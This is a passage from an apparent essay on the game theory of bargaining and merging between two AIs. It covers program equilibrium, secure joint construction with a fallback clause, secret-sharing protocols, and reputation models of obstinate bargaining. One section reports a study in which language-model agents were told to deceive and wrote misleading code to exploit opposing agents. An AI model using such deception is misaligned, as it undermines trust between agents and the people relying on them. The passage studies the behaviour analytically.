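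Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for games with many rounds. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In Oesterheld's design, each simulation stands in for an earlier round, so the programs can respond to each other as if they had a shared history, even though they interact only once.

With a third AI, each program in the simple version has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is more than one whenever ε is below a half, and the simulations can then multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates the others using shortened versions of the list, so every simulation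 is closer to stopping than the one that started it.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's most general result is a folk theorem, the usual name for theorems about how wide a range of outcomes an equilibrium can sustain. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the swap, this is 1 for each AI, because an AI that keeps its stock gets at least 1. For two players, the theorem says that some program equilibrium sustains any outcome the players could produce by their choices, including random ones, provided that each gets at least its security level. (With three or more players, the minimum can be somewhat higher.)

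The proof extends the idea of a program that checks for a copy of itself. The players pick a target outcome, and each submits a program that contains its part in that outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its minimum payoff. Since the target gives every player at least that much, nobody gains by deviating.

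In the swap, a program loses nothing by punishing a deviator, because keeping the stock is the best reply anyway. In other games, punishment could mean starting a war that also damages the punisher. A program that punishes every difference in the text would start that war even if the only difference were a misplaced space.

The theorem shows how much programs can achieve when they can read each other's code, but it is little help in choosing among the possible deals. Suppose the AIs' programs make B hand over every time and A hand over only 40% of the time. A gets 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 on average, and B gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is an equilibrium, because B would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. The even swap, which gives each side 3, is also an equilibrium, and so is both sides always keeping, which gives each side 1.

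Other designs have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues found that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but don't show how to resolve it. Cooper and colleagues showed that their programs, given shared random numbers, can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than the minimum. Without shared randomness, no program that works by simulation can sustain all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

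A proof about FairBot shows that it will hand over to partners of a certain kind. It doesn't show that FairBot, or the AI that submitted it, pursues its goals well, which is what the sceptic in the 2017 thread asked for. As Filan remarked to Oesterheld, the early copy-checking programs just follow a fixed rule and don't calculate what would best serve anyone. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that the approach requires whoever chooses the programs to be rational, rather than the programs themselves.

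This is mostly good news for the bargain between two AIs, because B's conduct is what matters to A. If B chooses its program foolishly, the deal may fail, but A's program still protects A's no-deal payoff (or nearly all of it, if A relies on simulation) as long as B's program really controls B's stock. Barasz and colleagues were cautious about the practical value of their result. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will now cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, mainly because their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

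### Language models that read and write such programs

People have held tournaments for programs that read each other's code, with mixed results. Oesterheld recalled one from around 2014 in which many entries only searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained those words but defected.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models do any better. They first measured how well models read such code, using 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In the hardest version, the researchers removed all comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct answers for some models.

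| Model and method | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the stronger models, so they were not just recognising famous strategies by name. But even the best model misjudged about one program in eight, and all the models did worse on programs that act partly at random. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The task is easier than the one two bargaining AIs would face, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anyone's code.

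Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and allowed a third group to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs played ten rounds. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

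The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore the agents they faced. The honest agents relied mainly on defensive measures and lost only a moderate amount to both of the other types.

The agents' programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. This suggests that much of the cooperation came from repetition, a far older solution than program equilibrium. Two AIs that hand over all their resources in a single exchange can't use tit for tat, because they have no past moves to respond to.

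Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that cared only about their own score took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers describe these results as approximate program equilibria. The simulation compares only three sets of instructions, so it cannot show that no other program would do better. The researchers also didn't use formal verification, so the experiment doesn't test programs like FairBot. They mention an earlier study by Hutter in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could see each other's policies but still did not settle on cooperation.

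A mediator is another way to deal with the large number of equilibria. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator step in before the AIs meet, when their owners choose which agents to deploy. In one of their constructed examples, two owners each pick a format for their agents' negotiation. If both pick free-form language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both pick a structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if they pick different formats, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, their combined payoff averages 11/6, compared with 8 when they coordinate.

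The mediator could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both owners. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. Or the mediator could promise a bonus of 8 to an owner who picks free-form language while the other picks the structured format. Each owner then does better with free-form language whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

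Another of their examples shows that mediation can leave one side worse off. Two owners choose between expensive and cheap models for contract bargaining, and the second owner can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Without a mediator, both pick cheap models, the second owner uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner's payoff falls to 3.85. That owner would refuse the ban if it could, so the mediator needs the power to impose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz have in mind online platforms that control which tools agents can use. Two AIs more powerful than any such platform would have to agree to the mediator's rules themselves, and they would accept only rules that leave both better off.

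## The view that a well-built protocol needs no proof

Even when two AIs can read each other's code, each still has to find out whether the program it is shown is the one that controls the other's resources. The defender of the merger in the 2017 thread wanted to avoid this problem by having the two AIs build a new machine together. The idea was about nine years old by then, and its earlier versions include a rule for what happens if one side fails to hand over its resources, which the four steps of 2017 lack.

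### From trading to merging

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list about advanced AI, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but increase their agency costs, the costs of having people with their own aims run a business for its owners.

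Dai thought that merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could create a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI would pursue exactly the goals its makers gave it, so it would have no continuing agency costs. The makers would only have to check it once, during construction. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying which code an existing AI is running.

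Dai inferred that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined goals, with a trusted third party verifying that every member does. He noticed that this process might stop when only two blocs remain, because nobody is left to act as the third party. Two AIs bargaining alone would have the same problem from the start.

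Tim Freeman's supervised rebuilding, described earlier as an alternative to attestation, needs no third party. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a program S. They both monitor the construction of a new machine, A′, and see that it runs S. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B doesn't need to know what A was running, because A no longer controls anything.

In 2009, Dai pointed out on LessWrong that a small change turns this procedure into a merger. B also shuts down and gives its resources to A′, which runs a program that both AIs have agreed on. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction" and admitted that he was simply assuming it would exist. He argued that it was as plausible as the more popular assumption that AIs can know each other's source code, since Freeman's method could provide either.

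When a reader objected that merging does nothing to solve the bargaining problem, Dai replied that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. The AIs have to reach an agreement in some other way, and the merger then enforces it. He had also dropped his first idea for the joint machine, a statistical method for combining two agents' beliefs and goals, because it doesn't ensure that each AI has enough reason to merge. In the earlier example, the stronger AI would come out of a war with 80 of the 100 units, so it would refuse to join a successor that gave each side 50, even if a principled formula produced that split.

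A weighted sum of utilities can also give everything to one side. Suppose the successor has 20 units to divide between A's goals and B's, and each AI values every unit equally. The successor gets the highest total by spending all 20 units on A's goals if their weight is above one half, and all 20 on B's if it is below. At exactly one half, every split is equally good. A later commenter on LessWrong suggested that the AIs bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the weight. An even lottery would be worth 10 units to each side on average. The draw would have to come after both AIs had handed over their resources, because an AI that had already lost would have little reason to hand over its own.

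### The fallback clause

One critic of the 2009 proposal considered two AIs that each rebuild themselves separately. One of them has to go first, and its new version cannot safely commit to anything until it has verified that the other has rebuilt itself too. Dai's answer was a fallback clause, a rule that the two AIs put into the joint successor before either transfers anything:

- If B fails to transfer its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would.
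- If A fails to transfer its resources, the successor acts exactly as B would.
- If both transfer, the successor carries out the deal.

A can then transfer its resources without having to predict what B will do. If B also transfers, A gets the benefit of the deal. If B doesn't, A's resources belong to a machine that will use them just as A would have.

Slepnev wanted something more rigorous than a description in words. He asked for a model simple enough to program in Python, with two small programs that go through the merger. Dai replied with a game in four stages:

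1. Each player sends a string of text to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct string, with the string as its program. If the two strings are identical, it builds only one machine.
3. Each player chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves from then on.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

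In the equilibrium Dai described, both players send the same program and both transfer their resources. The program cooperates if both players did this and defects otherwise.

If the ordinary game is the swap, sending a different program fails for the same reason it did with the program that trades only with its copy. B could also try to cheat in a new way, by sending the right program but keeping its stock. The machine then controls only A's stock and doesn't hand it over, so B gets 1 instead of 3, and A still gets its no-deal payoff.

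Once both players have sent this program, transferring is also B's best choice whatever A does. If A transfers, B gets 3 by transferring and at most 1 by refusing. If A keeps its stock, the machine keeps B's stock too, as B would have done itself, so B loses nothing by transferring. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. A player with a weakly dominant strategy doesn't have to predict what its opponent will do.

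The construction service makes the problem easier in the model than it is in reality. It builds exactly what the players ask for, favours neither of them, and always knows who has transferred. That makes it a trusted third party, which two AIs bargaining alone don't have. They would have to watch each other instead, and the model leaves out how they would do that.

### Two kinds of fallback

Dai conjectured that players who can merge can reach the same agreements as players who can read each other's code. Slepnev and other participants in the discussion proved this for two players, using a simplified version of the merger. Each player names a plan for both players and a fallback strategy for itself. If the plans match, the joint machine carries out the shared plan. If they differ, the players use their fallback strategies. Any outcome that gives each player at least its security level is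 then an equilibrium, which is the same range of outcomes as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

The joint machine has an advantage when a plan includes a lottery, because it can draw a random number. Two separate programs need a trick. Each player could submit a 0 or a 1 along with its program, and both programs could follow one plan if the sum is even and another if it is odd. If A picks its number at random, B cannot change the odds. But if B sees A's number before choosing its own, it can decide the result, so the trick seems to need either a simultaneous exchange or some cryptography.

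The fallback strategies in this proof also differ from Dai's clause because, like the punishments in Tennenholtz's proof, they may have to hurt the player who uses them. Suppose each AI has 50 units without a deal, but either could start a war that leaves both with 20, so neither can guarantee itself more than 20. A fallback of war could then enforce a deal that gives A 90 and B 30, because B prefers 30 to 20. Under Dai's clause, B would refuse this deal and keep its 50.

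Dai's clause therefore enforces fewer deals, but it is much safer. If B refuses by mistake, A falls from 50 to 20 under the war fallback but keeps its 50 under Dai's clause.

### Deviations that do not pay

Many protocols are meant only to ensure that a party that deviates ends up no better off, which is much less than the 2017 comment claimed. The war fallback is an example, since B gets 20 by refusing and 30 by accepting.

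Work on secret sharing shows how much such a protocol assumes about the other side. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) study players who each hold a share of a secret and need the other shares to reconstruct it. Each player wants to learn the secret and may also want to be the only one who does. Like the swap, a simple exchange of shares fails because a player can receive the others' shares without sending its own.

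Their solution is to hide which exchange matters. In each round, a mediator gives the players new shares. With probability α, these are shares of the real secret. Otherwise, they are shares of zero, which everyone knows is not the secret. The players exchange these shares and, if the result is zero, go on to another round. A player who withholds its share is therefore gambling. If the round was real, it alone learns the secret. If the round was a dummy, the other players notice that a share is missing and stop, and nobody learns anything. (Two players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic calculation, at the price of a small chance that someone breaks the cryptography.)

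Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the swap, so that a player gets 3 if both learn the secret, 4 if it alone does, 0 if only the other does, and 1 if nobody does. Withholding a share is then worth

4α + 1 × (1 − α) = 1 + 3α

on average. This is no more than 3 as long as α is at most two thirds, so cheating doesn't pay.

Now suppose that being the only one to know the secret is really worth 10 to B, and A doesn't know this. With α at two thirds, withholding is worth 7 to B on average, so B will cheat. Deterring B would require an α of at most two ninths, and A can't work that out without knowing B's payoffs. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that no such protocol for two parties can work without the parties' actual utilities or at least a bound on them. With more than two parties, a single mechanism can work for a wide class of utilities.

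Even the right α doesn't protect A from an opponent that cheats against its own interest. With the original payoffs and α at one half, if B withholds its share, it gets 2.5 on average instead of 3. A gets 0.5, half its no-deal payoff.

A protocol of this kind therefore assumes that B is competent and that A knows roughly what B wants, which are two of the things the sceptic said no AI could prove to another. The problem is worse if B cares about something outside the deal. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, gives the example of an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. By his account, Israeli Arab voters preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him for mistreating them, even though this helped Sharon. Their behaviour makes no sense to someone who knows only how they ranked the two candidates. An AI might similarly turn down a profitable merger to impress a third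 AI.

### When a deviation really does help

The 2017 claim is almost exactly right for zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player in a small zero-sum game.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | 5 |
| Second row | 1 | 2 |

The row player does better in the first row whichever column the other player picks. The column player then pays least by picking the first column, so the equilibrium payment is 3. If the column player switches to the second column, perhaps because of a bug, the row player gets 5. If the row player deviates, the column player pays 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call the 3 a saddle point because it is the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column.

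The same is true of every two-player zero-sum game. By definition, a player cannot gain by deviating unilaterally from an equilibrium. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, the deviation cannot hurt the other player, who gains whatever the deviator loses. The row player can therefore safely choose the first row without any proof that the column player is rational.

But two AIs in a zero-sum game have no reason to make a deal, because there is no surplus for them to share. When a deal does create a surplus, a deviation can destroy some of it, and then both sides can lose. If the payoffs are in a common unit and B deviates,

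change in A's payoff = B's loss − surplus destroyed

In a zero-sum game no surplus can be destroyed, so A gains whatever B loses. In a merger, the surplus destroyed can easily be larger than B's loss, in which case A loses too.

### A refusal that costs the other side 10

Suppose each AI holds 50 units and a merger would give each of them 60, for a total surplus of 20. They build the successor with Dai's fallback clause, and A transfers its resources, but B refuses to transfer its own. The successor then uses A's 50 units as A would have, and B keeps its 50. B's refusal has destroyed the surplus of 20, of which B loses 10 and A loses the other 10.

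B's refusal leaves A with 50, the same as with no deal and 10 less than with the completed deal. A is not better off in either comparison, so the fallback clause does not make every deviation help the other side. The missing 10 would have to come from B, for instance from a deposit that B forfeits by refusing.

The clause does ensure that a refusal leaves A no worse off than having no deal. This is weaker than the 2017 claim, but it holds whatever B's reason for refusing. A has its 50 units whether B is malicious, has a bug, or has goals that A never suspected, which a protocol that only makes cheating unprofitable can't guarantee.

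Abraham and colleagues have a name for a stronger kind of protection, which is immunity. Suppose σ is the strategy that all the players agreed to follow. It is t-immune if

u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ)

for every group T of at most t players, for every strategy τ_T those players might use instead, and for every player i outside the group. The left side is what player i gets when the group deviates and everyone else keeps to the agreement. The right side is what player i gets when everybody keeps to it. Immunity therefore uses the completed deal as its baseline. In the merger, the right side is 60 for A and the left side is 50 if B refuses, so the merger is not immune to one deviating player.

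*Gamu Blue (2024)* describes immunity as security against Byzantine players, a computer science term for participants who may do anything. It contrasts this with resilience, security against a group that deviates to benefit its own members. A protocol is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1.

Abraham and colleagues also give an equivalent definition of immunity, in which the goals of up to t players can change by chance, in any way, before the game starts. An immune protocol would therefore protect A against unknown goals as well as blunders. Their example of why this matters is file sharing, where a self-interested user should download files and never share any. A study they cite found that almost 70% of users on one network, Gnutella, shared nothing, while nearly half of all responses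 came from the top 1% of hosts. A designer who assumed that every user was selfish would have overlooked the few who kept the network going.

Their protocols can combine resilience with tolerance of arbitrary players only if there are enough players. The least demanding of their results requires n, the number of players, to be greater than 2t + k. Tolerating one arbitrary player (t = 1) and one self-interested deviator (k = 1) therefore takes at least four players. With two players, the condition fails if either may behave arbitrarily. The theorem only gives a condition under which the protocols are sure to work, so it doesn't prove that immunity is impossible for two players. In the merger, though, immunity fails because the 10 units that A is missing depend on resources that B has kept.

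### Dominant strategies and faulty players

The fallback clause made transferring a weakly dominant strategy, but Eliaz shows why this doesn't completely protect A from B's irrationality. He studies groups in which up to k players may be faulty, meaning that they don't act in their own interest and nobody knows who they are or what they will do. In his k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is its best choice whatever up to k others do, as long as the remaining players follow theirs. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if k is 0, and it requires every strategy to be weakly dominant if k covers all the other players. With two players, these are the only possible cases.

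Eliaz then points out that a good strategy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. His example is a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is weakly dominant. Suppose the item is worth 100 to A and 70 to B. If both bid truthfully, A wins, pays 70, and gains 30. But if B bids 120 by mistake, B wins and pays 100. A could have won only by bidding more than 120, and would then have paid 120 for something worth 100. A's bid was still the best it could have made, but B's mistake cost A the 30 it would have gained.

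The merger has the same weakness. A was right to transfer its resources, since it could not have done better by keeping them, but it still ends up 10 short because of what B did.

Eliaz therefore also requires the mechanism to produce a desired outcome even when up to k players depart from their equilibrium strategies. He proves that this is possible for a broad class of goals if the number of players, n, is at least three and k is less than n/2 − 1, so tolerating one faulty player takes at least five players.

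In his mechanism, each player announces everyone's preferences and an outcome that would be right for those preferences, and the result depends on how many players agree. With five players, one of whom may be faulty, any outcome that four support goes ahead whatever the fifth announces. If only three agree, their outcome goes ahead unless the other two jointly propose an alternative. The alternative wins only if, according to the preferences the majority announced, neither dissenter likes it better than the majority's outcome. The dissenters therefore gain nothing by objecting if the majority told the truth, but they may have a reason to object if it lied.

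Two AIs can't settle a disagreement this way. If A reports that B never transferred its resources and B reports that it did, there is no majority to decide who is right. Other AIs could serve as witnesses if A and B could find some they both trusted. But even a perfect witness could only establish that B refused to make the transfer, and A would still be 10 units short.

### How much trust is still necessary

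The fallback clause can be valuable without doing everything its defender claimed. One way to measure its value is to ask how confident A has to be that B will complete the deal. Let p be the probability that B transfers its resources, and f the number of units A has left if B refuses. A gets 60p + f(1 − p) on average by going ahead, and 50 by staying out. Going ahead is better if

p > (50 − f) / (60 − f)

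The table gives the result for several values of f.

| Units A has left if B refuses | Probability that B completes the deal must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 45 | 33% |
| 49 | 9% |
| 50 | 0% |

Without any protection, A could lose everything if B refuses, so A would have to be more than 83% sure that B won't refuse for the attempt to be worthwhile. With a perfect fallback clause, any chance of success makes it worthwhile. A then doesn't need proof that B is rational, which is the part of the 2017 claim that holds up.

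The other rows cover cases where the clause is imperfect. If A loses just 5 of its 50 units when a merger fails, it should go ahead only if it thinks B is more than 33% likely to complete the deal, so evidence about B becomes useful again. A can therefore do without proof only if a failed attempt leaves it almost exactly where it started.

A must lose little if the attempt fails. The two AIs have to use resources to build the successor and monitor the site, and A doesn't get its share back if B refuses. A may also give away information. To act exactly as A would, the successor must contain A's way of making decisions, and B gets to inspect the successor before transferring anything. B could then refuse the deal and use what it learned about how A would fight. A successor that only returned A's resources would reveal less, but A would have to stay switched on to receive them.

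The successor also has to recognise a failed transfer. One critic in 2009 insisted that an irrevocable transfer of authority must be observable. Dai's clause, as he stated it, covers only the case in which a party either transfers its resources or doesn't. B might hand over 45 of its 50 units and hide the rest, or secretly keep a way to take back what it handed over. The same critic mentioned resources that cannot be divided, such as privileges and obligations towards outsiders. The AIs would have to agree beforehand on how the successor treats a partial transfer and how it can tell that something is missing.

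A must not become easier to attack during the transfer, and whether it does depends on the order in which the two sides hand things over. If A's weapons stop working for an hour while the successor takes control of them, B could attack then, and A would end up with less than 50. The clause doesn't improve A's position if B was going to attack anyway, because A's no-deal payoff was already low.

Finally, A must be able to trust the successor. If B has hidden a flaw in it, A could lose everything it transfers, even if B completes every step of the deal. A therefore still needs strong evidence about one program, the successor, though A helped design it and watched it being built.

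## The view that a bargainer can gain by not being known as rational

A fallback clause can make it safe for two AIs to hand over their resources, but it doesn't determine how they divide the gains. They could split the merger's 20-unit surplus ten and ten or nineteen and one. The argument so far has assumed that an AI would prove it is rational if it could, but in a dispute over shares, it may prefer to leave the other side in doubt.

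In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer who cannot back down has an advantage over one who can. Suppose B cannot accept less than 15 of the 20 units, and A knows this. A can have 5 units or nothing, so a rational A takes 5. B gets 5 units more than an even split because it cannot compromise. The result is the same whether B bound itself on purpose, runs on badly written code, or has a strange conviction about what it deserves. Now suppose A proves that it always does what is best by its own goals. It would then accept 1 unit rather than nothing, so B can demand 19.

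Even a bad memory can help a bargainer. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a forgetful player who receives offers from a player with perfect memory. The forgetful player can't adapt its behaviour to each stage of the negotiation, so it may rationally reject a poor offer even in the last round, hoping for a better one later. The other player therefore makes good offers more often as the deadline approaches. The drawback is delay, which remains just as likely when the players are very patient and the deadline is far away.

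Doubt about rationality can also help both sides. Suppose two AIs repeat the swap of resources exactly 100 times. Neither has anything to lose by keeping its stock in round 100, so both keep it. Since that will happen whatever they do in round 99, they have no reason to trade then either. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so two AIs that know each other to be rational never trade. In 1982, the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that a small doubt changes this. If A thinks B might be a simple program that plays tit for tat, a rational B gains by imitating that program, and A gains by going along with it. Both then hand over their stock until near the end. If both sides proved they were rational, they would lose this cooperation.

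When two AIs divide a fixed surplus, however, the type worth imitating is one that demands too much.

### A standoff between two rational players

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two players who have to divide a surplus of size 1. Each player has a small chance of being obstinate and is otherwise rational. An obstinate player always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational player prefers to settle early, because a share x agreed at time t is worth x · e^(−rt) to a player with discount rate r.

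Suppose A and B each demand 0.6, each has a discount rate of 0.1 per day, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The demands add up to 1.2, so one side has to give way. A rational A can concede and take the 0.4 that B leaves, or it can pretend to be obstinate and hope that B concedes first, which would give A 0.6.

To find out how long a rational player holds out, suppose A delays conceding for a very short time dt. The delay reduces the value of its 0.4 by 0.1 × 0.4 × dt. But if B concedes at a rate of λ_B per day, there is a chance of λ_B × dt that B gives way in that time, which gains A the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. A is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the cost equals the gain:

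0.1 × 0.4 = λ_B × 0.2

So λ_B is 0.2 per day. For any demands α_A and α_B and any discount rate r_A, the same steps give

λ_B = r_A (1 − α_B) / (α_A + α_B − 1)

and swapping A and B gives A's rate. If B conceded faster than this, A would certainly wait, and if B conceded more slowly, A would give in at once. Neither could be part of a standoff in which both sides are willing to hold out, so each player concedes at random, at exactly the rate that keeps the other one indifferent.

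A rational A expects 0.4 from the standoff. It would also get 0.4 by conceding immediately, so it is indifferent between conceding and waiting. B also expects 0.4, so the two expect a total of 0.8 from a surplus worth 1. They lose the other 0.2 to delay, since at these rates the standoff lasts about two and a half days on average.

Holding out also builds a reputation for obstinacy. A starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate. If A has not conceded after ten days, B should put the chance at 7%, and after twenty days at 55%. The chance reaches 100% after about 23 days, because every rational player would have conceded by then. If both are obstinate, they never agree, but the chance of that is one in 10,000.

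Making obstinacy rarer does not shorten the typical standoff. If each side has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, the rates remain 0.2 and both players still expect 0.4. Only the longest possible standoff between rational players changes, growing from 23 days to 69. A tiny doubt about each side's rationality is therefore enough to waste a fifth of the surplus.

### What a one-sided proof costs

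Now suppose A proves it is not obstinate, while B still has a 1% chance of being obstinate. A concedes at once, so B gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4.

Abreu and Gul credit the main idea behind this result to the game theorist Roger Myerson. Suppose A plans to hold out for a while. It won't wait forever for an opponent that looks more and more obstinate, so it will concede by some last moment. Just before that moment, a rational B would rather wait a little longer than settle for less, and an obstinate B never concedes. A therefore gains nothing by waiting and should concede earlier. The same reasoning applies to that earlier moment, and so on back to the start. If both players can make offers often enough, there is almost no delay, and the order in which they make offers doesn't matter.

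A doesn't have to remove all doubt to lose its position. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives a formula for the chance that the weaker side concedes immediately. When both sides concede at the same rate, it is

1 − z_A / z_B

where z_A and z_B are the chances that A and B are obstinate, and A's is the smaller. If A's chance is 0.1% and B's is 1%, A gives in immediately 90% of the time. B then expects 0.58. Both players are almost certainly rational, but B gains 0.18 over the even case because it is ten times as likely to be obstinate.

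A gets 0.4 whether or not it offers a proof. Its proof saves the fifth of the surplus that the standoff would have wasted, but B gets all of it. A would do better if B offered the same proof. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two players split the surplus almost evenly if they know each other to be rational, are equally patient and can make offers quickly. The table combines the two models, with A's payoff first.

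| | B proves it is not obstinate | B proves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A proves it is not obstinate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A proves nothing | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

A never gains by offering proof that it is rational. If B offers no proof, A gets 0.4 whether or not it offers one, and if B offers a proof, A gets 0.1 less by offering one too. The same is true for B. But both do better if they exchange proofs than if neither offers one. An AI could therefore reasonably refuse to go first but agree to an exchange in which neither proof counts unless both arrive.

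A loses its position by proving that it will back down, which is a fact about its conduct. Proving its competence would not show that it will back down, since a highly competent AI might have bound itself to demand 0.6 and never less. A would gain by proving that it had done so, because a rational B would concede as soon as it saw the evidence, and A would get 0.6. Attestation could supply this evidence, so a technology that helps AIs trust each other could also help them make credible ultimatums. If both AIs bind themselves in this way, neither gets anything.

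### Why the most stubborn demand is not the best

The example allows only one demand, 0.6. Abreu and Gul also study players who can choose which of several obstinate types to imitate, and in that case a modest demand can be stronger than a larger one.

Suppose A demands 0.5 while B still demands 0.6, and each again has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The demands now overlap by only 0.1, and B gets 0.5 by conceding. B loses more by waiting than before and gains less by winning, so A has to concede at a higher rate, 0.5 per day, to keep B willing to wait. Because A is expected to concede at that rate, its reputation for obstinacy grows quickly if it holds out. B concedes at a rate of only 0.4, so B is the weaker side and gives in immediately about 60% of the time. A expects 0.46 and B expects 0.5, so both do better than the 0.4 they get when A demands 0.6. If the chance of obstinacy on each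 side is one in a million, A expects 0.49.

Abreu and Gul prove a general version of this. If the players can choose from a wide range of demands, and the chances of obstinacy on both sides shrink towards zero together, the delay disappears. A's share approaches

r_B / (r_A + r_B)

so equally patient players split the surplus evenly, and A gets three quarters if B is three times as impatient. Two AIs that are almost certain of each other's rationality could therefore reach an efficient deal without a perfect proof from either. The danger for A is in removing nearly all doubt about itself while doubt about B remains.

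These results depend on what kind of irrationality the players consider possible. Abreu and Gul mention a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. A rational opponent could offer that 80% to test whether it faces such a type, and then who makes offers and when could matter again. An AI's possible malfunctions may not resemble a fixed demand, and nobody has a good estimate of how common each kind would be.

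There is some evidence that people behave qualitatively as the model predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining experiments, and the participants imitated them.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An AI can also discourage greedy demands without keeping its opponent uncertain, by announcing a rule for refusing unfair offers and proving that it will follow the rule.

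Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and have agreed on 5 each, but A then demands 6. If B always accepts, A can gain by demanding 9 next time. If B always refuses, both get nothing, even if A made an honest mistake about what was fair. B can instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to ask for its fair share. For any demand d above 5, B accepts with a probability just below 5/d.

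| A demands | B accepts just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

A does not gain by demanding 6, but the demand still hurts B, who expects about 3.3 units instead of the 5 it would get from the completed deal. B is still better off than with no deal, which would give it nothing. Nobody gets the missing units. The rule therefore protects B only if A acts in its own interest and knows about the rule. If A demands 6 because of a bug, B bears almost the entire loss.

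The rule also requires B to sometimes refuse A's demand for 6, which looks irrational because B gets 4 units by accepting and nothing by refusing. An AI that always chose the better option at that moment would accept every time, and A would know it. B therefore has to bind itself beforehand, for example by handing the decision to a program that A can read. A must also be sure that B cannot replace a random draw it dislikes. So B does best here by making its conduct completely transparent.

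### When both sides can bind themselves

If one AI can make a credible commitment, the other probably can too. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes what might happen if both can. The model has two AIs, Alice and Bob, and divides their interaction at a time T, when each first knows which program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each one reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as leave the resource alone or start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, each program does what it said it would do.

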